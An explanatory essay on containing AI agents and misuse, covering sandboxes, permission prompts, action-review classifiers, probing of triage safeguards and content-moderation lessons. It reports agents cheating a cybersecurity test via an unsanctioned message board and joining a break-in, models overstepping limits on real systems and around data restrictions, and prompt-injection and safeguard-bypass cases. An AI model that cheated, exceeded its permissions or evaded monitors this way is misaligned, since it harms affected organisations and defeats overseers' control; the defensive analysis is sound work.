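Most of the work of sandboxing an agent comes at the start. On Linux, the user installs two small packages, and someone decides which folders and servers the agent needs. If this takes two hours for a project in which the agent takes 10,000 actions, the setup time is less than a second per action. A person who spent ten seconds approving each action would need about 28 hours. The next 10,000 actions would add almost no work to the sandbox. Because the sandbox takes so little time per action, the threshold rule favours covering every action,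 even when the risk is very small.

Stronger isolation adds more overhead. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compares the lightweight sandbox in Claude Code with the full virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) in Claude Cowork, the company's office agent. The virtual machine takes longer to start, but Anthropic chose it because most office workers can't judge a command that an agent wants to run, whereas programmers often can.

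### A person approves each action

Claude Code originally read files freely but asked the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to object when a decision seemed worth their attention.

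A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, which replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts. This resembles the decline that Mackworth found in people watching a pointer for rare jumps.

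An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that it missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point over the classifier alone. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. People might be more careful with their own files, but they would have to be far more careful to match the classifier.

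### A classifier decides which actions go ahead

Anthropic calls its automatic system auto mode. It handles an action in up to three steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions such as reading a file or editing one in the project folder, where the user can usually undo a change.
2. For anything else, a classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

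The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain malicious instructions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user.

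Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history.

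The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. An agent can also try again after a block. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 43% of the time, which is a good reason to limit retries. A false alarm matters less, because the agent usually has to make just one more attempt.

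Later tests gave mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system with artificial examples, and Anthropic responded with changes that reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so it is hard to tell from that test how much the classifier adds.

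Ambiguous instructions are harder for permission checks to handle. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios in which 81% of the actions that should have been blocked got through. Many were edits to project files, which the fixed rules allow without consulting the classifier. The miss rate is probably lower in ordinary work, but the test shows that a classifier can't block actions that the rules don't send to it.

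Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference may partly reflect who chose each mode and what they were working on. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

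### Everything runs inside fixed limits

A sandbox makes most permission decisions unnecessary, because only actions that would cross its limits need approval. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%.

OpenAI's Codex has such limits by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the version on a user's computer can edit files and run commands in the current project but has no network access. It must ask before going beyond these limits. Even inside the project, it can't change the version history or Codex's own settings. Web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of live ones. The cloud version connects to the network to install software, then removes any secrets and disconnects before the agent starts work. By contrast, Claude Code users had to turn on Anthropic's sandbox themselves when it was released in October 2025.

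Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a breakdown of 10,000 typical Codex actions at OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Crossed the boundary after automatic approval | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

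Users who approved actions themselves would have faced 720 interruptions. With a second AI agent reviewing these actions, they faced three.

The sandbox boundary acts as triage here, flagging 7.2% of actions for a closer check. It flags actions based only on what they would reach, which avoids having to guess what the user or the model intends. It also limits the harm from the actions it doesn't flag. An agent confined to one folder without network access can at worst ruin that folder, whereas a harmful request that a classifier misses can do its full damage. Users still need backups, because the reviewer never sees damage inside the folder.

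The reviewer also makes mistakes. It denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the denial rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%, although they considered most of the additional misses minor. They warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and can't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

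### A two-stage check of every command

A developer can also check every command, whether or not a sandbox is in place. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a two-model cascade against the hidden uploads in their experiment. A small classifier with 66 million parameters takes about 4 milliseconds to rate each command safe, warning or critical, based on the command alone. Critical commands go to a language model with 2 billion parameters, which uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request justifies them.

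On 10,007 commands, the small classifier caught every malicious upload but flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. Adding the language model reduced false alarms to 1.73% and still caught every malicious upload, with an average delay of 520 milliseconds per command. A larger commercial model reduced false alarms to 0.67% but raised the delay to almost two seconds. A smaller one missed two malicious uploads that the classifier had caught.

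Every malicious command in the test contained the same upload, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the cascade detects this command in many different conversations. Other attacks might still get past it. The classifier was not trained on this command, which is encouraging, but one example can't establish how well it generalises.

The delay may be shorter in practice than in the test. The cascade sent 42.9% of commands to the language model, but the published rates imply that about a third of the test commands were malicious. If almost all commands were legitimate, the cascade would send only about 16%, and the average delay would be about 200 milliseconds. A task with 200 commands would then take 40 seconds longer and have three or four false alarms. The false alarms would be tolerable if the agent could try another method, but not if each one stopped the work until a person responded.

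### What universal limits cost

Once set up, a sandbox is most burdensome when a task needs the network, for example to download a software package. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because every new capability needs configuring.

Isolation can also interfere with other protections. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic let administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but acknowledged that this was not the same as live monitoring. In the original design, any failure during the virtual machine's startup also made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside.

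Some users remove limits they find inconvenient. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Some of these users may have been working in a separate container, where switching off the checks is reasonable. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same problem with Codex, whose full-access mode removes the sandbox.

A looser sandbox can prevent more harm than a strict one if users turn it off less often. Suppose a strict sandbox prevents 90% of the harm in sessions where it is on, but users turn it off in a quarter of sessions. If all sessions are equally risky, it prevents 67.5% of the total harm. A looser sandbox that prevents 80% but stays on in 95% of sessions prevents 76%.

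Exceptions weaken a sandbox more gradually. By June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A rule that permits every command beginning with "python", for example, allows any Python program to run. Trębacz and colleagues found such rules among a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users. One person's settings allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

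Approving a website can also allow more than it appears to. Claude Cowork had to be able to connect to Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent send a user's documents to someone else's account on those servers. The sandbox had checked the destination, but not whose account would receive the files. Anthropic now describes an approved address as permission to use everything available there.

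Developers can limit these exceptions. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any program run but keeps narrow ones. OpenAI (2026) requires Codex to stay in a sandbox when its own staff use it, and users can't override this. Its network policy allows expected websites, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Common commands that only read information can run outside the sandbox without approval. This keeps the exceptions under central control, but someone has to update them as work changes.

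Fixed limits have these drawbacks, but they can stop some attacks that nothing else can. In a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send out login details. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that compared the agent's actions with the user's wishes would have found no conflict. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the login details out of Claude's reach would have prevented the leak regardless of who gave the instruction.

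### Isolated agents that reached outside systems

Serious failures in 2026 occurred in tests that were supposed to contain the agents. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test, and 700 of them joined the break-in.

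Sandboxing every agent does not make the agents independent of one another. If they can all reach a shared service, they may be able to communicate through it. Sandboxes with the same design also have the same weaknesses, so once one agent finds a way out, the others may be able to use it too. Developers should therefore test what a group of agents can do together and monitor any service they share.

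OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, so the models reached those systems without breaking out of the sandbox.

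The models had received the same wrong information as the staff, in instructions stating that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that this may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. It also blames the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company now recommends telling a model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access. This instruction still applies if the network settings are wrong, and it avoids a false description that may mislead the model.

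The errors also went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million of them, or just under 2%, to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

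A single sandbox set-up can protect thousands of runs, so one wrong setting can expose all of them. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions may still catch the next one, but a sandbox with an open connection blocks no outside traffic. Checking the connection takes no longer before 1,000 runs than before one.

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for cybersecurity tests require a sandbox that has no internet access by default and a check of that setting before every evaluation. Testers should first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for ways around it. During the test, a monitor should stop any run that goes beyond its permitted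 scope.

Some tests deliberately allowed internet access. In one, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This result is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it shows how much these tests had depended on the model respecting limits that nothing enforced. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests.

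Less dangerous tests caused problems too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on access to data, among other actions. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company described the impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the earlier incidents, but it still cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

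In August, Anthropic had focused its strictest rules on cybersecurity tests, where the danger was easiest to foresee. The October measure applies to every internal evaluation, so staff no longer have to predict which ones might go wrong. Isolating every agent is easier to justify in testing than in a product, because a developer can often replace live websites with copies, though this makes the tests somewhat less realistic. An agent booking a flight for a customer needs the real website, so the developer has to leave the connection open and rely on narrower limits, such as which sites the agent can visit and which actions need approval.

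## How adversaries get around triage, and what limits them

A sandbox with no network connection restricts an agent in the same way however the user words a request. Triage is less dependable because attackers can adapt to it. If a check misses 40 of 100 harmful requests in a test, that figure holds only while attackers keep sending similar requests. Once they learn which requests the check flags, they can send others, and the harm shifts to unflagged requests, where a targeted safeguard does nothing.

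### Trial trips through airport security

Airports faced this problem long before AI services did. In the late 1990s, US airlines began using a computer system called CAPS to choose passengers for closer inspection. It scored passengers by comparing their ticket purchases with a secret profile of likely terrorists, then flagged those with the highest scores, roughly 3–8% of the people on each flight. It also picked a few passengers at random.

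Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued that secrecy did not protect the profile, because passengers could see whether the system had picked them. Staff searched the bags of those it picked, questioned them or sent them to a separate line. A terrorist group could send members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing illegal, and note who was not picked. It could then choose one of those members for an attack without learning what was in the profile.

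They compared profiling with random selection at equal cost. Suppose an airport can search 8% of passengers closely. A close search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time, and ordinary screening does so 25% of the time. If the airport picks all 8% at random, the chance of catching the attacker is

0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%.

If the airport instead picks 6% of passengers by profile and 2% at random for close searches, the chance of catching an attacker is 26% plus half the probability that the profile flags the attacker. A profile that flagged 60% of attackers would raise the chance to 56%, almost twice that of random selection. A profile that flagged 6% would do as well as random selection. If the group has used trial trips to find people the profile doesn't flag, and so reduced that share to zero, the chance is 26%, because three-quarters of the close searches go to people the group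 no longer sends.

The researchers also simulated 7,000 attacks for each of several combinations of trial trips and score distributions. Profiling became worse than random selection when the group waited for a member to complete four trips without a flag, even when terrorists had much higher scores on average than other passengers. The real distributions were secret, so the researchers had to guess them, and they chose the 75% and 25% arbitrarily. With these numbers, profiling is only three percentage points worse than random selection, but it is 30 points worse than the airport might expect (26% instead of 56%).

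AI users can run trials much faster than airline passengers can. They learn the result within seconds from a refusal or a fallback notice, and they can change the request instead of finding another person. *Carnival Booth* assumes that the police have no reason to arrest someone who flies unarmed, but a failed attempt to get dangerous help from an AI model can itself be evidence of misuse.

### The threshold rule after probing

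In the example of a million requests, the check flagged 50,000 requests, including 60 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose attackers probe it until it catches only 10 of the harmful requests, while still flagging 50,000 requests in total. The risk among flagged requests falls from 1 in 833 to 1 in 5,000, and the risk among unflagged requests rises from 1 in 23,750 to about 1 in 10,600. Targeting is now the best choice only if *eL*/*c*, the harm prevented per harmful request divided by the cost of the safeguard per request, is between 5,000 and about 10,600. Before the probing, the range was 833 to 23,750.

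The table gives the net gain from each arrangement as a multiple of *c*, leaving out the cost of triage.

| *eL*/*c* | Flagged requests only, before probing | Flagged requests only, after probing | Every request | Best choice after probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 70,000 | −30,000 | −800,000 | No safeguard |
| 8,000 | 430,000 | 30,000 | −200,000 | Flagged requests only |
| 15,000 | 850,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | Every request |

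Targeting was the best choice in all three rows before the probing. Afterwards it is best only in the middle row, where it has lost 93% of its value.

The developer may not notice the change. Reviewers who examine only flagged requests would see harmful cases fall from 60 to 10 and might conclude that misuse had declined. A random sample of 60,000 unflagged requests would contain five or six harmful ones on average, up from two or three, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

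Not every attacker will adapt. If half the harmful requests come from attackers who do, sensitivity falls to 35%, and at an *eL*/*c* of 15,000 universal coverage is only slightly better than targeting. But these attackers are probably more skilled and persistent than the rest, so their requests may do more harm on average, in which case counting missed requests understates the loss.

Universal coverage helps only if the safeguard withstands probing, and attackers can also look for weaknesses in a second classifier that reads every request. If they learn to avoid half of its effect, *eL*/*c* falls from 15,000 to 7,500. Covering every request would then cost more than the harm it prevents, and targeting would again be the better choice, though barely worthwhile.

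### What probing costs the attacker

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that probing can discourage an attacker. They imagine a lone terrorist who will attack only with at least a 25% chance of success. Ordinary screening would stop him 20% of the time and a close search 85% of the time, and the profile has a 60% chance of selecting him for the close search. Without a trial trip, his chance of success is

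0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%,

so he attacks. If he makes a trial trip first, there is a 60% chance that the profile flags him and he gives up. Otherwise he attacks with an 80% chance of success. His overall chance is now 0.4 × 80%, or 32%, so probing has made a successful attack less likely.

With these figures, adding a second person would reverse the result. If two people can make trial trips and their results are independent, the chance that at least one avoids a flag is 64%, and the group's chance of success rises to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett note that in other examples probing can discourage groups too. They also question whether groups have unlimited members and whether intelligence services would fail to connect those members. In an AI service, an attacker can use a new wording or a new account instead of a new recruit, so these two objections are weaker unless accounts are hard to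 get and the developer can link them.

Probing an AI service takes time and leaves traces. A developer can count failed attempts, restrict the account and ban its owner. This is a serious loss for someone with a verified professional account, but matters much less to someone with a free account they don't care about keeping. An attacker who gives up may also turn to another company's model, just as a terrorist put off by airport security may choose a different target.

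### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Another way to make probing harder is to hide whether a request was flagged. Anthropic tried this when it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard against requests for help in developing the most advanced language models. Fable still answered the requests this safeguard flagged, but less effectively and without telling the user, whereas Anthropic's other new classifiers openly sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

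A hidden safeguard can cover fewer requests than a visible one. Someone who sees a refusal can try similar requests until one gets through, so a visible safeguard also has to cover requests close to the ones the developer wants to stop. Users who can't tell when a safeguard has acted have more trouble working out which requests it covers, so the developer can make that margin smaller.

Protests began within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, critics also worried that academic researchers couldn't measure the model's abilities properly. Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that these requests would instead go visibly to Opus. "We made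 the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Goldman, adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not it was hidden. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the launch, accepts Anthropic's reasons for restricting this work as legitimate but calls the secrecy a serious mistake.

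Users have a strong claim to know when a developer has deliberately weakened an answer. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another tool, but one who unknowingly gets a poor answer may build on it. Secrecy also affects users whose answers were never weakened. At a rate of 0.03%, the safeguard would alter 300 of every million requests, but anyone who got a disappointing answer on a related subject would have reason to wonder whether it had been weakened.

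Visible mistakes are also easier to correct. The Understanding AI article reports that Fable switched to the weaker model when the writer asked it "What is protein?" on June 10. By the time the article appeared, Fable answered the same question normally. If the safeguard had been hidden, the writer might never have known there was anything to report.

A developer can still tell users that a safeguard has acted without publishing the threshold or the features that triggered it. The airport system worked this way, however, and attackers could still defeat it with trial trips. Secrecy is easier to justify for monitoring than for the quality of answers. If a developer has told users that it reviews traffic for misuse, it can give a normal answer, record the exchange and investigate later. An attacker then gets no immediate sign of detection, and a legitimate user gets full service. But a harmful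 request also gets a full answer, so this approach suits campaigns that take many steps better than requests where one answer could do great damage.

### The Amazon report and the retrained classifier

Two days after the launch, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the government before it imposed the export controls that took Fable offline.

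The researchers got Fable to find vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask.

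A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the controls by fixing the weakness or pausing access. An official said other models did not reach the level of ability that made Mythos a national security concern. A bypass is more worrying in a stronger model because the next bypass might give access to abilities that other models lack. But Amazon's findings, as Anthropic describes them, did not show that this bypass had done so.

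The retrained classifier's success rate of over 99% applies to one known technique, so it does not show how many other attacks the classifier would miss. Anthropic did not publish how many more false alarms the change caused in routine coding and debugging, which makes it hard to judge whether the change was worthwhile.

Suppose, for illustration, that 200,000 of a million requests concern coding, the new classifier unnecessarily sends an additional 0.5% of them to the weaker model, and each switch costs the user 20 cents. That adds up to $200 per million requests. If attackers can get the same help from Haiku 4.5, blocking it in Fable prevents almost no harm, so the classifier isn't worth even $200. If the same technique could be extended to abilities that only Fable has, the classifier could easily be worth far more.

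Anthropic classified the Amazon technique as inside its safety margin, which somewhat supports the second possibility. Closing a gap in that margin restores the distance between what attackers can reach and what the developer most wants to protect. Anthropic also had a practical reason to act, because both models were offline while it worked with the government on the new safeguard.

Amazon welcomed the result. Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in its *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the most important purpose of these safeguards was to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research. Moussouris wanted models to help defenders find vulnerabilities. Anthropic later moved towards her position by letting Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws.

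### Checks that don't depend on a flag

Random checks make probing less informative, because a request that got through once may not do so again. Suppose a developer examines a random 1% of unflagged requests and recognises harmful ones half the time. A single harmful request has a 0.5% chance of being caught, but a campaign of 200 has a 63% chance of being caught at least once. The checks can therefore detect long campaigns, but they give almost no protection against harm that needs only one answer. Press's square-root rule also directs checks to low-risk accounts, giving them a larger share than they would get in proportion to their risk.

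The idea that random checks deter attackers comes mainly from physical security. *Randomness at Airport Security* (Schneier, 2007) discussed a programme at Los Angeles International Airport that relied on unpredictability. The choice of whom to check has to stay unpredictable until the check takes place. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* (2012) responded to reports that passengers could read their level of screening from the bar code on a boarding pass, and suggested rolling dice at the checkpoint instead. For AI services, random samples are clearly useful for measuring missed harm, but their value as a deterrent rests on this analogy. An attacker with a disposable account may not care about being caught after getting the answer.

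A universal minimum, a level of protection from which no request is exempt, works even when nobody knows who will attack. Chakrabarti and Strauss calculated that improving ordinary screening from 25% to 40% would raise the chance of catching an attacker under random selection from 29% to 42.8%. Martonosi and Barnett reached a similar conclusion with a formula for the chance of stopping an attacker, which is approximately

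*p* + *C* × *d*,

where *p* is the success rate of ordinary screening, *C* is the chance that the profile flags the attacker, and *d* is the additional success rate of a close search. With *p* at 20%, *C* at 50% and *d* at 30 percentage points, the total is 35%. To raise it to 40%, an airport could improve ordinary screening by five points or the profile by about 17. Improving the profile might still be cheaper per point, but probing can undo that improvement by reducing *C*, whereas it leaves *p* unchanged unless attackers also learn to beat ordinary screening.

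Direct evidence from AI services supports this remedy. A probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic for cybersecurity misuse and passes what it flags to a classifier, and red-teaming suggests that such cascades are hard to beat. Anthropic also tested an automated attacker that could start again or return to an earlier point after a block. It completed 57% of a set of mostly simple cybersecurity tasks with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards, but 5% with Fable 5. The classifier is still a targeted safeguard, though, because it checks only flagged traffic. The protections that work without any flag are the probe itself, the model's training to refuse, and fixed limits on what an agent can reach.

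### Making repeated attempts harder

A monitor that connects many requests can find attacks whose individual steps look harmless. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) built one for language models that looks for clusters of harmful requests across separate conversations. In tests, it reduced misuse, but attacks split into innocent-looking parts could still often evade it.

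Attackers are harder to stop when the developer can't connect their accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studied this problem with 91 tasks, divided into 365 requests, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same operations. If legitimate requests keep arriving in familiar groups while attacks come through new ones, a defence can concentrate on the unfamiliar groups and wrongly block few people. But if legitimate requests also arrive in new groups that look just like the attacker's, stronger protection must block more of them. Most of the people affected would be newcomers, which gives developers another reason to offer them a way to verify who they are. A monitor that combines requests can also mistake unrelated harmless ones for parts of an attack.

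Limits on repeated attempts work only if new accounts are hard to get. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a safeguard, a limit of 20 attempts per account gives someone with one account about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone with 50 accounts can make 1,000 attempts, which raises the chance to 63%. The limit also burdens security professionals most, because their legitimate work triggers many flags.

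AI companies already restrict accounts after repeated flags, but the evidence that this stops determined attackers is indirect. Anthropic ran a contest with the security company Gray Swan that paid people for bypassing Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic warned that the results might overstate how well the safeguards work, because participants could not fully automate their attacks or go back to an earlier point after a block. It evidently expects attackers to benefit from easy retries, but the contest did not compare participants with and without them.

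Rewards for reported weaknesses give skilled people a reason to tell the developer what they find. By June 5, the public part of the contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which produced two bypasses for particular tasks and none that worked generally. Most of those attempts were made on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's. The number of attempts shows that rewards can attract a lot of testing, but not how much misuse they prevent, since a criminal may expect to earn more by keeping a bypass secret.

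Anthropic opened another reward programme for Fable 5 when the model returned. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating how severe reported bypasses are. The draft has four criteria: how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion because Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit demonstration. A developer using such a scale might decide that a similar report didn't justify a classifier that interrupts more programmers.

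## What content moderation shows

Large social platforms have been choosing between checking everything and checking selected items for much longer than AI services have, and they have published figures from periods when they changed their approach. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. According to the board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, Meta told the board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily.

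### How platforms divide the work

Platforms can use hash matching to check every upload for known illegal material, though it can't find new material. Software reduces each image or video to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known material. These hashes change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so altered copies usually still match. The check needs little computing power, and nobody has to judge the content again, because someone did that before adding its hash to the list.

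Meta's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases, illustrate this limit. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) counts over 1.7 million reports in three months. More than 1.4 million concerned photos and videos that people had shared, and a list of known files could identify some of these. Another 281,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult asking a child for images. Detecting those interactions requires another method.

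Platforms use classifiers to find new violations. A platform can remove a post automatically if the classifier's score is very high and send less certain cases to human reviewers. In 2019, YouTube said that software was good at spotting spam and adult content, where violations often look alike, but that hate speech needed human review because so much depends on context. Meta also uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models predict with high confidence that the posts break no rule.

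Platforms rank posts for review by severity, likely reach and the probability of a violation, because the worst posts may spread if reviewers work in order of arrival. Suppose one post has a 90% chance of breaking the rules and will get 100 more views, while another has a 20% chance and will get 100,000. If the violations would be equally serious, reviewers should start with the second post, because removing it would prevent an expected 20,000 harmful views instead of 90.

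For everything else, platforms rely on user reports. These let platforms triage posts without scanning them, but they arrive only after someone has seen a post and chosen to complain.

### YouTube's reliance on software in 2020

In spring 2020, the pandemic kept most of YouTube's human reviewers away from work. YouTube explains in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it let its software remove many videos without human review. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy. Limiting the software to flagging what the remaining reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online.

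YouTube removed a record 11.4 million videos from April to June, up from 6.1 million the previous quarter, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism rose faster. The table also includes the numbers of appeals and reinstatements from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

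| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

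Removals and appeals both nearly doubled, so uploaders appealed about the same share of removals as before. Appeals succeeded twice as often, which is a clearer sign of falling accuracy than the rise in appeals.

The true error rate is very uncertain. If the reinstatements were correct, at least 1.4% of removals were mistakes, but most uploaders never appealed. If unappealed removals had been wrong as often as appealed ones, half of all removals would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably far too high, because people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal.

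In a normal quarter, reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. Mistakes rose because there were fewer reviewers, so many videos that would have been cleared were removed. A classifier that works well as the first stage of a cascade can make too many mistakes when its decisions are final.

YouTube limited the damage by making the consequences milder. It stopped issuing strikes for removals made without human review, unless it was very confident of a violation. Users who accumulate strikes can eventually lose their accounts. The milder consequences may also have discouraged appeals, since uploaders had less to lose.

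The benefit is harder to measure. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views, so the software often removed videos before they could do harm. But these counts include harmless videos, and the pandemic may have changed what people uploaded. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Removed Twice As Many Videos Between April and June* reports that YouTube later brought human moderators back.

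### Meta's narrower scanning since 2025

Meta moved in the opposite direction on January 7, 2025. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's announcement that filters that had scanned "for any policy violation" would now focus on illegal and high-severity violations. Meta would wait for someone to report less severe violations before acting on them, and would require more confidence before removing a post. Meta relaxed some of its hate speech rules at the same time, so later changes in its figures have more than one possible cause.

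Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding removals made against large spam attacks. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. Its next report, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), put the reduction at more than 75%.

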